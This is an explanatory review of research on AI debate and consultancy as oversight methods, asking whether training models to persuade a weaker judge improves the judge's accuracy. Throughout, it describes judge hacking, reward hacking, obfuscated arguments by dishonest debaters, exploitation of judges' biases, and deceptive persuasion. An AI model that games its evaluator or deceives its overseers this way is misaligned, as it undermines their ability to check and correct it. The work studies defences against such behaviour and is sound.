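# Whether training debaters to persuade raises or lowers judge accuracy

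## Debate, consultancy and what judge accuracy measures

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads their arguments and decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Training rewards a debater when the judge picks its answer, whether or not that answer is true. Does rewarding a model for convincing a judge weaker than itself make the judge right more often or less often?

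Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that judges answered reading questions more accurately as two opposed debaters became more persuasive, but less accurately as a single unopposed adviser became more persuasive. Arnesen, Rein and Michael, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained the models themselves to win and also found that judge accuracy rose in debate, but they saw no clear trend for the single adviser.

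### Why the judge is weaker

Developers shape a language model's behaviour largely by scoring its outputs and training it to produce more of what scores well. This works only as far as the scorer can tell good outputs from bad, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of a model writing code for people who cannot tell by reading it whether it will run. Checking a solution to a graduate-level physics problem takes expertise, as Arnesen and colleagues point out, and checking a literature review takes time that the person may lack. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) warn that human feedback may become hard to use across a wide range of tasks if AI systems come to match or exceed people at them.

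Models can stand in for human judges, but they too may be weaker than the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider it natural for a developer to use each generation of model as the judge when training the next.

When a model is rewarded for a judge's approval, training reinforces any outputs that trigger the judge's systematic errors. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained small models on school arithmetic, using other models as judges and giving them no answer key. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The trained model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, nearly five times the size of the trained model, accepted the answer.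 During training, the judges approved more and more answers, while accuracy on new problems stayed roughly flat or fell.

Judge hacking means winning verdicts through the judge's errors instead of by being right. Human judges are also vulnerable to it because they rely on prior beliefs, intuitions and biases. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note that advanced systems may learn to exploit these.

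Debate adds a second model that is rewarded for pointing out an incorrect sum, but it would also be rewarded for convincing the judge that a correct sum is wrong. Adding an opponent therefore does not guarantee an honest equilibrium, in which each side's best strategy is to argue for the truth.

### One question, argued two ways

Arnesen and colleagues drew their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice reading questions about short stories. They paired the right answer with the wrong one that human annotators had marked as the best distractor. One question is why the family is travelling together in James Gunn's *The Gravity Business* (1956), in which four generations land a cheap spaceship on a small green planet. Answer A is that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and answer B is that they hope to make money. The story supports B, because the family is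 hunting for uranium and other radioactive metals, and one character complains that the trip "was going to make us all filthy rich".

In the debate, two copies of the same trained model each receive the full story, the question, both answers and an assigned side. The judge receives the question and the answers but never the story. The debaters write their opening speeches at the same time, so neither sees the other's first. Debater A quotes Reba, the mother of the youngest child, who expects to have "a good-sized community built up". Debater B quotes the grandfather's boast about the hundred million dollars he made.

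In the second turn, each debater reads both openings and writes a reply. A dismisses the grandfather's words as a personal grievance that has no bearing on the family's purpose. B answers that Reba is talking about having more children, and that nothing in the story suggests a religious motive. Software compares every quotation with the story and flags any that do not appear in it. The judge then reads all four speeches, with the order of the debaters randomised, names a winner and states a confidence between 50% and 100%.

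Both of those quotations are genuine but poor evidence. Reba speaks her line only after the ship has refused to take off, when she is trying to make the best of being stranded. The grandfather is boasting about money he had already made from inventing the ship's drive, but B presents the boast as the reason for the journey. A judge who cannot read the story knows little more than that the words appear in it. Only the other debater can supply the missing context, and in the abridged transcript that Arnesen and colleagues print, B never mentions that the family was stuck.

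Consultancy, which Julian Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a comparison for debate, removes the opponent. The experimenters assign one model, the consultant, an answer to defend, which is correct half the time. Suppose the consultant is assigned answer A in the spaceship question. It reads the story and writes a speech for the missionary theory, perhaps with Reba's line in it. It then writes a second speech, with instructions to find new material but only its first speech to build on. The judge reads both speeches, with the same flags on the quotations, and decides whether A is right, although nobody has had any reason to bring up the context of Reba's line.

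The judge does get some help from the instructions, including a warning that the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The judge is also told that the answer is probably wrong if a consultant defending the right one would have had better arguments. Khan and colleagues also let the judge question the consultant between rounds. They capped the transcript at 900 words in both formats, with 300 words per speech for a consultant and 150 for each debater, so that judges in both had about the same amount to read.

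Forcing a model to defend a false answer half the time may make consultancy look worse than ordinary advice. For this reason, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer open consultancy, in which the model works out its own answer and argues for it.

### Accuracy and persuasiveness

Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict matches the true answer. With two answers on offer, guessing gives 50%. For consultancy, experimenters average over the cases where the consultant has the right answer and those where it has the wrong one. If it convinces the judge a fraction p of the time when it is right and a fraction q when it is wrong, then

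judge accuracy = (p + 1 − q) / 2

and the consultant's win rate, which is how often it gets the verdict on either side, is (p + q) / 2.

Training can raise a consultant's win rate while lowering judge accuracy. Suppose a consultant is assigned the correct answer half the time, and persuades the judge with probability p when arguing for the correct answer and q when arguing for the wrong one. In a hypothetical case where p = 0.80 and q = 0.40, the consultant wins 60% of the time and the judge is right 70% of the time. If training raises p to 0.95 and q to 0.75, the win rate rises to 85% and accuracy falls to 60%. If the consultant always won, accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing. Persuasion training raises judge accuracy only if it raises p by more than it raises q.

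A model that debates a copy of itself (self-play) wins half its debates however persuasive it is, because one side's win is the other's loss. Persuasiveness therefore has to be measured against other models. Khan and colleagues define a debater's win rate as the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they run each debate twice, with the debaters swapping sides, and average the results. A debater that scores above one half is the more persuasive of the pair.

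Judge accuracy, by contrast, should be measured in debates between copies of the same model. A strong debater may beat a weak one whichever answer it defends, and the judge will then be right about half the time because of the difference in skill, whatever the merits of the answers. Copies are equally skilled, so any advantage one side has comes from defending the truth. Later work, such as *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), has kept both definitions.

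A win rate describes one pair of debaters. To put many of them on a single scale, both 2024 teams computed Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a fraction

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

of their debates. Equal ratings predict an even split. A lead of 100 points predicts about 64% of the wins, and a lead of 400 about 91%. Only differences between ratings mean anything, so the zero point is arbitrary. The calculation needs no answer key either. Researchers can rank debaters by persuasiveness without knowing who was right, and then bring in the true answers to see whether judges do better with the higher-ranked ones.

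Khan and colleagues also give each debater two ratings, one for when it defends the correct answer and one for when it defends the incorrect answer. When a model debates a copy of itself, the formula predicts the judge's accuracy from the gap between these ratings alone. If the correct-side rating is 100 points higher, the predicted accuracy is about 64%. If optimisation raised both ratings by 300 points, the model would become far more persuasive, but the judge's predicted accuracy would not change.

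### Hidden text and visible tasks

The spaceship debate uses the hidden-text setting, in which debaters can read a source that the judge sees only through quotations. The judge may otherwise be as capable as the debaters. Khan and colleagues used the missing text as a stand-in for missing expertise, and they acknowledge that future models may surpass their human overseers in ways other than knowledge.

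In the visible-task setting, the judge sees the whole problem, and its only disadvantage is lower ability. Elasky and colleagues use programming problems and visual logic puzzles, while Kenton and colleagues have a smaller Gemini model judge a larger one's mathematics. Both groups also change the models' roles, so that a proposer offers its own solution and a critic assesses or attacks it. Elasky and colleagues allow the critic to agree with the proposer, while Kenton and colleagues increase the critic's reward as the judge's confidence in the solution falls.

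Debate may improve accuracy just by supplying evidence when the judge cannot read the story, since almost any relevant quotation is informative. If the judge can see a complete mathematics problem, they already have all the evidence, and the speeches can help only by making the solution easier to check. That kind of help is closer to what supervising a more capable system would require.

### Selecting arguments and training the model

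Experimenters make debaters more persuasive in two main ways. The one that takes less compute is best-of-N, in which they sample N versions of a speech and keep the one that a scoring model rates most convincing, without changing the debater itself. Khan and colleagues used N = 16 for their main comparison of debate with consultancy.

Training debaters to persuade changes judge accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues had a model write two alternative speeches at the same point in a self-play debate, played out both versions to the end, and used the judge's final confidence to train the model towards the better speech. Self-play is therefore both a source of training data and the standard test of judge accuracy in this research.

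Optimisation pressure is how strongly best-of-N sampling or training has selected a model's output to win. Best-of-16 can only choose among speeches the model would have written anyway. Training can teach the model to argue in ways it would almost never have sampled before, and some of these may be tricks that happen to work on one particular judge. A good result under best-of-N is therefore encouraging but limited evidence about what long training would do.

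### The accuracy of the proposer

Later studies also report proposer accuracy, which is how often a model that chooses its own answer chooses the correct one. This can't be measured for a debater with an assigned side, because the experimenters choose its answer. Proposer accuracy is central for Kenton and colleagues, who want to know whether training against a weaker judge produces a model that solves more problems.

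Judge accuracy is easily confused with proposer accuracy. If a proposer gets 90 out of 100 problems right and the judge approves every answer, the judge scores 90% without catching any errors. If the proposer improves to 95, the judge's score rises to 95% even though its behavior hasn't changed. To avoid rewarding blanket approval, Elasky and colleagues grade the judge by macro-F1, which scores its handling of correct and incorrect answers separately and averages the two. Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with the truth.

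## What theory predicts when both sides argue to win

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate and used game theory to explain why competition for the verdict should push two models towards the truth. It describes debate as a zero-sum game, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. The judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Each agent chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. When experimenters assign one debater a false answer, they test whether honesty is the best strategy. If the honest debater beats every liar, a model that is free to choose its answer will do best by being honest.

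The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening early would have missed a relevant fact, but the debaters didn't have to list every advantage of both places. The debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can tell which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play.

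Debate can let a weak judge check a count that nobody could make one by one, such as the number of primes below some huge number x. Alice states how many primes there are below x and how many there are below x/2. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again and Bob picks again, until a single number is left and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a number of 100 digits, this takes about 330 rounds. Irving and colleagues prove that, with optimal play, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who sees one answer and its supporting evidence can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues present these results as analogies, since no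 real model plays optimally.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Irving and colleagues hope that every Nash equilibrium of the debate game is honest, meaning that both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

The honest debater may not win, because the judge may stick to a false belief whatever that debater says. The PSPACE result suggests that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can settle. Irving and colleagues leave open whether people are above that threshold.

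Judge accuracy also depends on how the debaters play. If one is much stronger, it may win with lies that the other cannot refute, which is a reason to use self-play. Even evenly matched debaters may play badly. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, warn that a losing debater may deliberately complicate the debate to increase the role of chance, as Go players sometimes do. Training could also cycle. Once both agents are honest, they may lose the ability to expose lies, and one can then win for a while by lying again. A theorem about optimal play therefore does not settle whether accuracy rises steadily as debaters improve.

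### Debating a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tried the game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that never saw a whole image. They had trained it to recognise digits from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. A second judge, given only four pixels, reached 48.2%.

The debaters saw the full image. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the liar could choose pixels that fit its false digit. The debater whose digit the judge rated more likely won. The experimenters tried all nine false digits on each image and gave the liar the win if any of them beat the true digit. Even so, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

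Much of this advantage came from making the liar commit to a digit at the start. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

The successful lies were concentrated on a few digits. Dishonest debaters could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, probably because the rules allowed debaters to reveal only non-black pixels. An honest debater therefore could not disprove an 8 by showing black where one of its strokes should be.

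The experiment supports the central claim only in a narrow setting. The judge's original accuracy was measured on random pixels, whereas in the debate an honest player chose half of them, so part of the gain comes from better evidence. The debaters were also untrained and chose each pixel by searching through 10,000 simulated continuations, with full access to the judge. The results therefore approximate optimal play and do not cover the stages of training that would lead up to it.

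### Why equal gains cancel

Training raises accuracy in self-play only if it widens the gap between T, a model's Elo rating when it defends the true answer, and F, its rating when it defends the false one. A gap of 100 points gives about 64% accuracy, and a gap of 200 gives about 76%. If a model starts with a gap of 100 and training adds 250 points to T and 150 to F, the gap doubles and accuracy rises to 76%. If training instead adds 150 to T and 250 to F, the gap disappears and accuracy falls to 50%, even though the trained model would easily beat its earlier self from either side.

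Tricks that are equally useful to both sides cancel out. A confident tone or a neat closing summary may win a model many debates against a clumsier one, but it gives the model no advantage over a copy of itself.

The assumption that such tricks help both sides equally is a strong one. A debater with the facts on its side needs rhetoric less, so a trick that makes up for missing evidence will raise F more than T. A trick might also distract the judge from the evidence altogether, which would push verdicts towards chance and shrink the gap.

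Some evidence suggests that the true side has more to gain from practice. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) studied debates between skilled people in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and found that in 46% of the judges' mistakes, the honest debater could have used the story's evidence better. Khan and colleagues likewise traced most wrong verdicts in their debates to the correct debater performing poorly, usually by choosing bad quotations. Better debaters would avoid some of these mistakes. But the dishonest side would probably improve too, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, and counting the honest side's errors does not show which side would improve more.

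### The ceiling on consultancy

A consultant has no opponent whose improvement could offset its own. If p and q are again the rates at which it convinces the judge when it is right and when it is wrong, its win rate is W = (p + q)/2 and the judge's accuracy is A = (p + 1 − q)/2. Combining the two gives A = 1/2 + W − q, and also A = 1/2 + p − W. Since q cannot be less than 0 and p cannot be more than 1,

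A ≤ 1/2 + min(W, 1 − W)

Suppose the consultant wins 90% of the time. The judge's accuracy can then be at most 60%, however good the consultant's arguments are. It reaches 60% if the judge accepts every correct consultant (p = 1) and 80% of the incorrect ones (q = 0.8). The maximum accuracy rises to 80% at a win rate of 70%, and to 100% at a win rate of 50%.

Accuracy can rise even as its ceiling falls. If p goes from 0.6 to 0.9 and q from 0.4 to 0.5, the win rate rises from 50% to 70% and accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, below the ceiling of 80%. The judge can also keep the ceiling from falling by becoming more sceptical, since a judge who accepts only half of what consultants say keeps W at 50%. The ceiling matters when the judge is persuaded to accept nearly everything. Elasky and colleagues saw a tendency of this kind in open consultancy, where hearing the proposer defend its answer made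 judges more likely to agree with that answer, whether it was right or wrong.

A similar limit applies when the model chooses its own answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school arithmetic using their own verdicts as the reward, with no opponent and no answer key. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. By the end, the judge must have approved wrong answers in at least 74% of cases, so its accuracy was at most 26%. The same calculation gives an upper bound of 48% before training.

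Self-play debate has no such ceiling, because the average win rate stays at one half. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) uses the same fact to show that models are overconfident, since two copies of a model cannot both have a better than even chance of winning. Judge accuracy is the share of debates that the true side wins, which can be anything from 0 to 100%.

Judge accuracy can also fall further in debate than in consultancy. If a consultant wins 90% of the time, accuracy must lie between 40% and 60%, but debaters who are better at defending falsehoods could leave the judge wrong most of the time. A fall in accuracy under consultancy can therefore come partly from the higher win rate itself, whereas in debate the result depends entirely on whether training helps the correct or the incorrect side more.

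### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a way for the false side to gain the advantage. They had been testing debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions, and had changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions or shifting the meaning of their words. A dishonest debater could still often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could find. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

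Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a very large number that a quick test shows to be composite, though nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors, and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these is false but would have to factor the number to say which. If the debate moves on to one of the two claims, the dishonest debater splits that claim again. Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest debater might be able to explain that factoring is much harder than running the test. In their physics debates, they found no similar way to expose the dishonest argument.

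A dishonest debater can build these arguments with a fairly general method. It picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that this claim implies the answer, then supports the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, it is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost any conclusion.

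An honest argument can look much like an obfuscated one, which has a false step that nobody can locate. If 1 step in 100 is false, checking a step at random will find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100. One honest argument about a physics problem had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. The dishonest debater could say that there was probably a mistake somewhere, which is what an honest debater says about an obfuscated argument.

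The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power and could always find the flaw. For debaters with limited power, Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own resources. Training to win could therefore lower accuracy if models learned to obfuscate before they learned to answer obfuscation. However, the evidence comes from people who set out to break the rules, and it does not show how often trained models would find the same strategy.

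### Errors that every debater can exploit

Dishonest debaters can use obfuscation to defeat a judge who gets every individual step right. They can win more easily if the judge makes predictable errors. According to Carro and colleagues, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata showed in 2026 that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win.

Random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones because they tend to average out across several judges. But suppose a judge is right about 99 kinds of claim and always wrong about one other kind. The judge is 99% accurate on claims picked evenly from all 100 kinds, but accuracy could fall to zero if a liar can steer every debate towards the kind the judge gets wrong. Accuracy therefore depends on which claims debaters can reach, and training them to win pushes them to find the ones the judge gets wrong. Human judges have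 many weaknesses that debaters could exploit. Even trained judges are prone to anchoring, hindsight bias and errors in statistical reasoning, according to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries could help, since people with different biases may correct one another. A jury whose members share a bias will repeat it. When Carro and colleagues gave most of a panel of identical models the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and adding more models did not help.

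### Writing out the whole argument

Theorists have made more progress on obfuscation than on judge errors. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater needs only a realistic (polynomial) amount of computation to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, one debater writes out its full reasoning, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The liar cannot hide an error, because the honest debater can check the finished argument in about the time it takes to write one. The number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the argument.

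Human judgement is rarely a plain yes or no, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose a model is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one for a clear flaw. The model must predict what share of human raters would agree, say three quarters. If its opponent objects, raters examine that study, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

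The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- A person could in principle check the whole argument, and the model can write it all out.
- The debaters can predict human judgements accurately.
- Small shifts in those judgements do not add up to a large change in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this as a Lipschitz condition: if no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. The number of judgements needed grows with K², so the method saves effort only when K is small compared with the square root of the argument's length.

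The need for a complete argument is the most restrictive of these. A model may reach an answer by a short route that people cannot follow, and the version people can check may be far too long to produce. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses this difficulty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens if the human judgements are wrong on some questions.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) examines whether guarantees of this kind need an opponent. It develops doubly-efficient protocols in which a single model proves its answer to the judge.

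### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate that keeps the argument short by dividing it into parts and examining only some of them. One debater, the prover Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator Bob, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until a person judges the last one. Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she gets its direction right.

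Bob no longer has to find the flaw; he only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will most likely pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so her reward is small. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point. An honest Alice who knows the answers can do better by picking the subclaim where Bob's estimate is furthest from the truth. The rewards grow each round so that exposing his error in a later round outweighs her earlier losses.

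This works only if Alice knows the answer to every subclaim she uses and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose a claim about a drug depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of them support it. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. A proof with 100 indispensable steps has ρ = 100, because an error in any step ruins it. If Alice can find only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer kind of mistake, but it makes the method a poor fit for long mathematical proofs.

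The paper proves that, under these conditions, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which she commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it does not rule out a successful lie on any particular one. The paper's July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

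The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists and needs only moderately more computation than Alice's, but it does not show how to train him to find it. The proof constructs the strategy using the true answers at every step, which nobody would have in practice. Experiments are needed to test whether ordinary training finds such a strategy, and researchers have since tried the debate method in mathematics.

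Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, obtained a stronger guarantee for the same class of stable problems. Alice now states which of her subclaims are true, and Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, in which case she loses, or picks one to examine further. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, Bob can win by pointing out that a single error would overturn the majority. If she says that two thirds support her when fewer than half do, at least a quarter of the papers she counts do not support her, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by picking one of them at random.

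Honesty is then a dominant strategy for every individual question, meaning that each side does best by being honest whatever the other does. But catching a lie can take many debates. With ρ = 4, Bob's chance of following the lie through all five rounds may be as low as 1 in 1,024. Checking every branch would take far more work, since 99 subclaims at each step would produce about 9.5 billion branches. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses the human judge only as a source of answers, with no knowledge of how the judge arrives at them.

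All of these proofs take the human's answers as the standard of truth, so a judge who is reliably wrong about something can still reward the liar. The proofs also assume much stricter rules than those of the 2024 experiments, in which debaters gave free-form speeches about short stories. For debates like these, theory doesn't settle whether training will help the true side more than the false one.

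## Choosing the most persuasive arguments when the judge cannot see the text

Between December 2023 and January 2024, Khan and colleagues tested whether persuasion helps the true side in free-form debate. They relied mostly on best-of-N, which let them compare weak and strong persuaders under the same rules without training their main debaters.

### Building a more persuasive debater

The questions were about science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every annotator with unlimited time answered it correctly and fewer than half did so after 45 seconds with the story. The right answer was therefore clear to a careful reader but hard to find by skimming.

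Each debate had three rounds. Debaters were told to open with some background on the story, then attack the opponent's case, then answer the attacks on their own. They could plan in a private scratchpad before each speech. Software labelled each quotation as verified or unverified, ignoring differences in punctuation and capitalization.

At first, the judge ignored these labels. In a test on 150 questions, its accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers relabelled one side's genuine quotations as unverified. After they made the judge's prompt stricter, accuracy was low when the correct debater's quotations were labelled unverified and high when the incorrect debater's were.

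For best-of-N, a debater wrote N candidate speeches, and GPT-4-Turbo scored each one without access to the story. It read the speech next to a stock reply in which the opponent simply insisted on being right, and estimated the probability that the debater's answer was correct. In one example, a debater had to argue that a narrator does not see a con man called Gorb as a hero. One speech scored 99.98% and another 95.4%, so the debater used the first.

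Khan and colleagues also tried critique-and-refinement. A critic with access to the story wrote several criticisms of a speech, a scoring model picked the most helpful one, and the debater used it to revise the speech.

### Debate against consultancy

With GPT-4-Turbo in every role and best-of-16 speeches, the judge was right 76% of the time in debate and 54% in consultancy. A judge who saw only the question and the two answers was right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. A judge who could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time.

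Khan and colleagues first compared the formats on the 47 questions that they also gave to human judges. On a sample that small, an accuracy of 76% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. They then repeated the comparison on 400 questions with several model judges, and each was more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a judge with no help and a judge with the story, while consultancy closed about 13%, calculated from the figures above.

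In these results, debate is the better format at one level of persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues needed debaters of many different strengths to find out what happens as persuasiveness rises.

### Twenty debaters in a tournament

The experiment used 20 debaters, made from four models (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3) by varying the number of candidate speeches and critiques. Each debater met four others of similar rank. Every pair argued 291 questions from both sides, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and the results determined each debater's Elo rating. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 different questions, which were used to measure the judge's accuracy. Because the two sets of questions did not overlap, a debater could not get both a high rating and a high judge accuracy just by suiting one set of stories.

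Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo rating. Debaters also had higher ratings when they defended the true answer than when they defended the false one. This advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters, so in the terms of the previous section, T rose faster than F. By the Elo formula, an accuracy of 76% in self-play corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points for the true answer.

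The debater's underlying model affected its rating more than the method of selecting speeches did. Ratings were combined across three judges, with Claude 2.1 at best-of-1 set to zero. At best-of-16, GPT-4-Turbo was rated 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo −60, which gives GPT-4-Turbo an expected win rate of 76% in debates between them.

Much of the trend across the 20 debaters comes from comparing more capable models with less capable ones, and a more capable model is probably better at understanding the story as well as at persuading. The effect of selecting for persuasion is easier to isolate among debaters built on the same model. Khan and colleagues report that accuracy rose with best-of-N for both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, but Arnesen and colleagues, looking at the same results, call the direction of the trend ambiguous for debaters at the level of GPT-4.

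One reason may be that selection made little difference among the strongest debaters. GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-16 won 50.5% of its debates against best-of-32 and 50.4% against best-of-8. Even best-of-4 won 46.6% against best-of-16, a gap of about 24 Elo points. Such small differences in skill are unlikely to produce a clear trend in accuracy.

Khan and colleagues say that skill levelled off after best-of-16. They made the candidate speeches more varied for best-of-32, and suggest they may have made them too varied. Critique-and-refinement improved on a single unrevised speech but helped less than best-of-N. Combining the two methods was also less effective than using the same number of model calls for best-of-N alone.

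### Selecting for the judge's own taste

GPT-4-Turbo both scored the candidate speeches and judged the debates. Accuracy rose even though this arrangement should have favored speeches that exploited any systematic weaknesses the model had.

Khan and colleagues also tried selecting speeches with GPT-4-Base, a version of the model that was not trained to be an assistant, while keeping GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Accuracy fell and became less closely linked to debater skill. They suggest that different arguments persuade the two models. But GPT-4-Base also strongly favoured answers in a particular position, so it may have been bad at picking speeches. The comparison also reused the original Elo ratings, although the new speeches may have changed the debaters' skill.

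Some of the selected debaters' gains were specific to their judge. Claude 2.1 at best-of-16 ranked fourth when GPT-4-Turbo judged, but seventh when Claude 2.1 judged the same debates and eighth when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Accuracy still rose with debater skill under all three judges.

With 16 candidates to choose from, then, there was no sign of judge hacking strong enough to reverse the trend.

### Why incorrect consultants gained most

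In consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as Khan and colleagues increased N, and consultants defending wrong answers became more persuasive relative to those defending right ones.

Khan and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. The models' developers had already trained them on human ratings, so the models tended to argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones. Selection therefore had more room to improve the case for a wrong answer, and it let the model try deceptive arguments.

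One of their measurements fits this account. The scores of the 16 candidates for each debate speech varied more when the debater was defending the wrong answer. Many of those candidates were poor, and best-of-N discarded them. But this measurement comes from debate, where the true side's advantage grew. The account can explain why the wrong side has room to improve, but not why the two formats gave opposite results.

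In the opening round of a debate, the scoring model compared each speech with a stock reply, so a speech faced almost no opposition before it was chosen. Opening speeches were therefore selected under conditions close to those in consultancy. This suggests that debate did better than consultancy largely because the judge read both cases before deciding, and less because selection favoured honest speeches.

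The judge's willingness to agree also limited how accurate it could be with consultants. According to Arnesen and colleagues, Khan's judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, so its accuracy with them could not have exceeded 60%. For example, a win rate of 90% and an accuracy of 54% would mean that a consultant convinced the judge 94% of the time when it was right and 86% when it was wrong. Such a consultant has almost no room to improve at defending the truth, so nearly any further gain in its win rate must come from defending falsehoods.

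Some of this willingness came from the judge itself. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo sided with their consultant 72% of the time before they had trained it to judge or the consultant to persuade.

Khan and colleagues also tried taking the majority of repeated verdicts from the same judge, which raised accuracy by 4 points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting removes mistakes that vary between attempts, so its failure in consultancy suggests that the judge was making the same mistake each time, as it would if it tended to accept the consultant's answer.

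Khan and colleagues plotted consultancy accuracy against win rate. Where the trend was statistically significant, they fitted a line after adding an artificial point at a win rate of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. The point is correct by definition, but nobody measured it, and it helps determine the line's slope. The measured points are therefore better evidence than the line of how quickly accuracy fell.

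### Quotations helped and arguments hurt

Khan and colleagues tested what the judge was relying on by removing parts of the speeches. In one version debaters could only quote the story, and in another they could only argue, without quotations. They ran both versions in debate and in consultancy, with best-of-16 speeches from GPT-4-Turbo.

In both formats, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with the usual mixture of quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate because it let the side with the wrong answer explain the evidence away. Khan and colleagues kept the mixture because it is easier for people to read and closer to how people would use such a system.

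In these experiments, the more persuasive debaters used longer quotations and more verified ones, while the weaker debaters were more likely to invent or repeat quotations. Selecting speeches by either method also increased the average number of verified quotations. Because the judge's instructions rewarded verified quotations, choosing speeches for that judge tended to show it more of the story.

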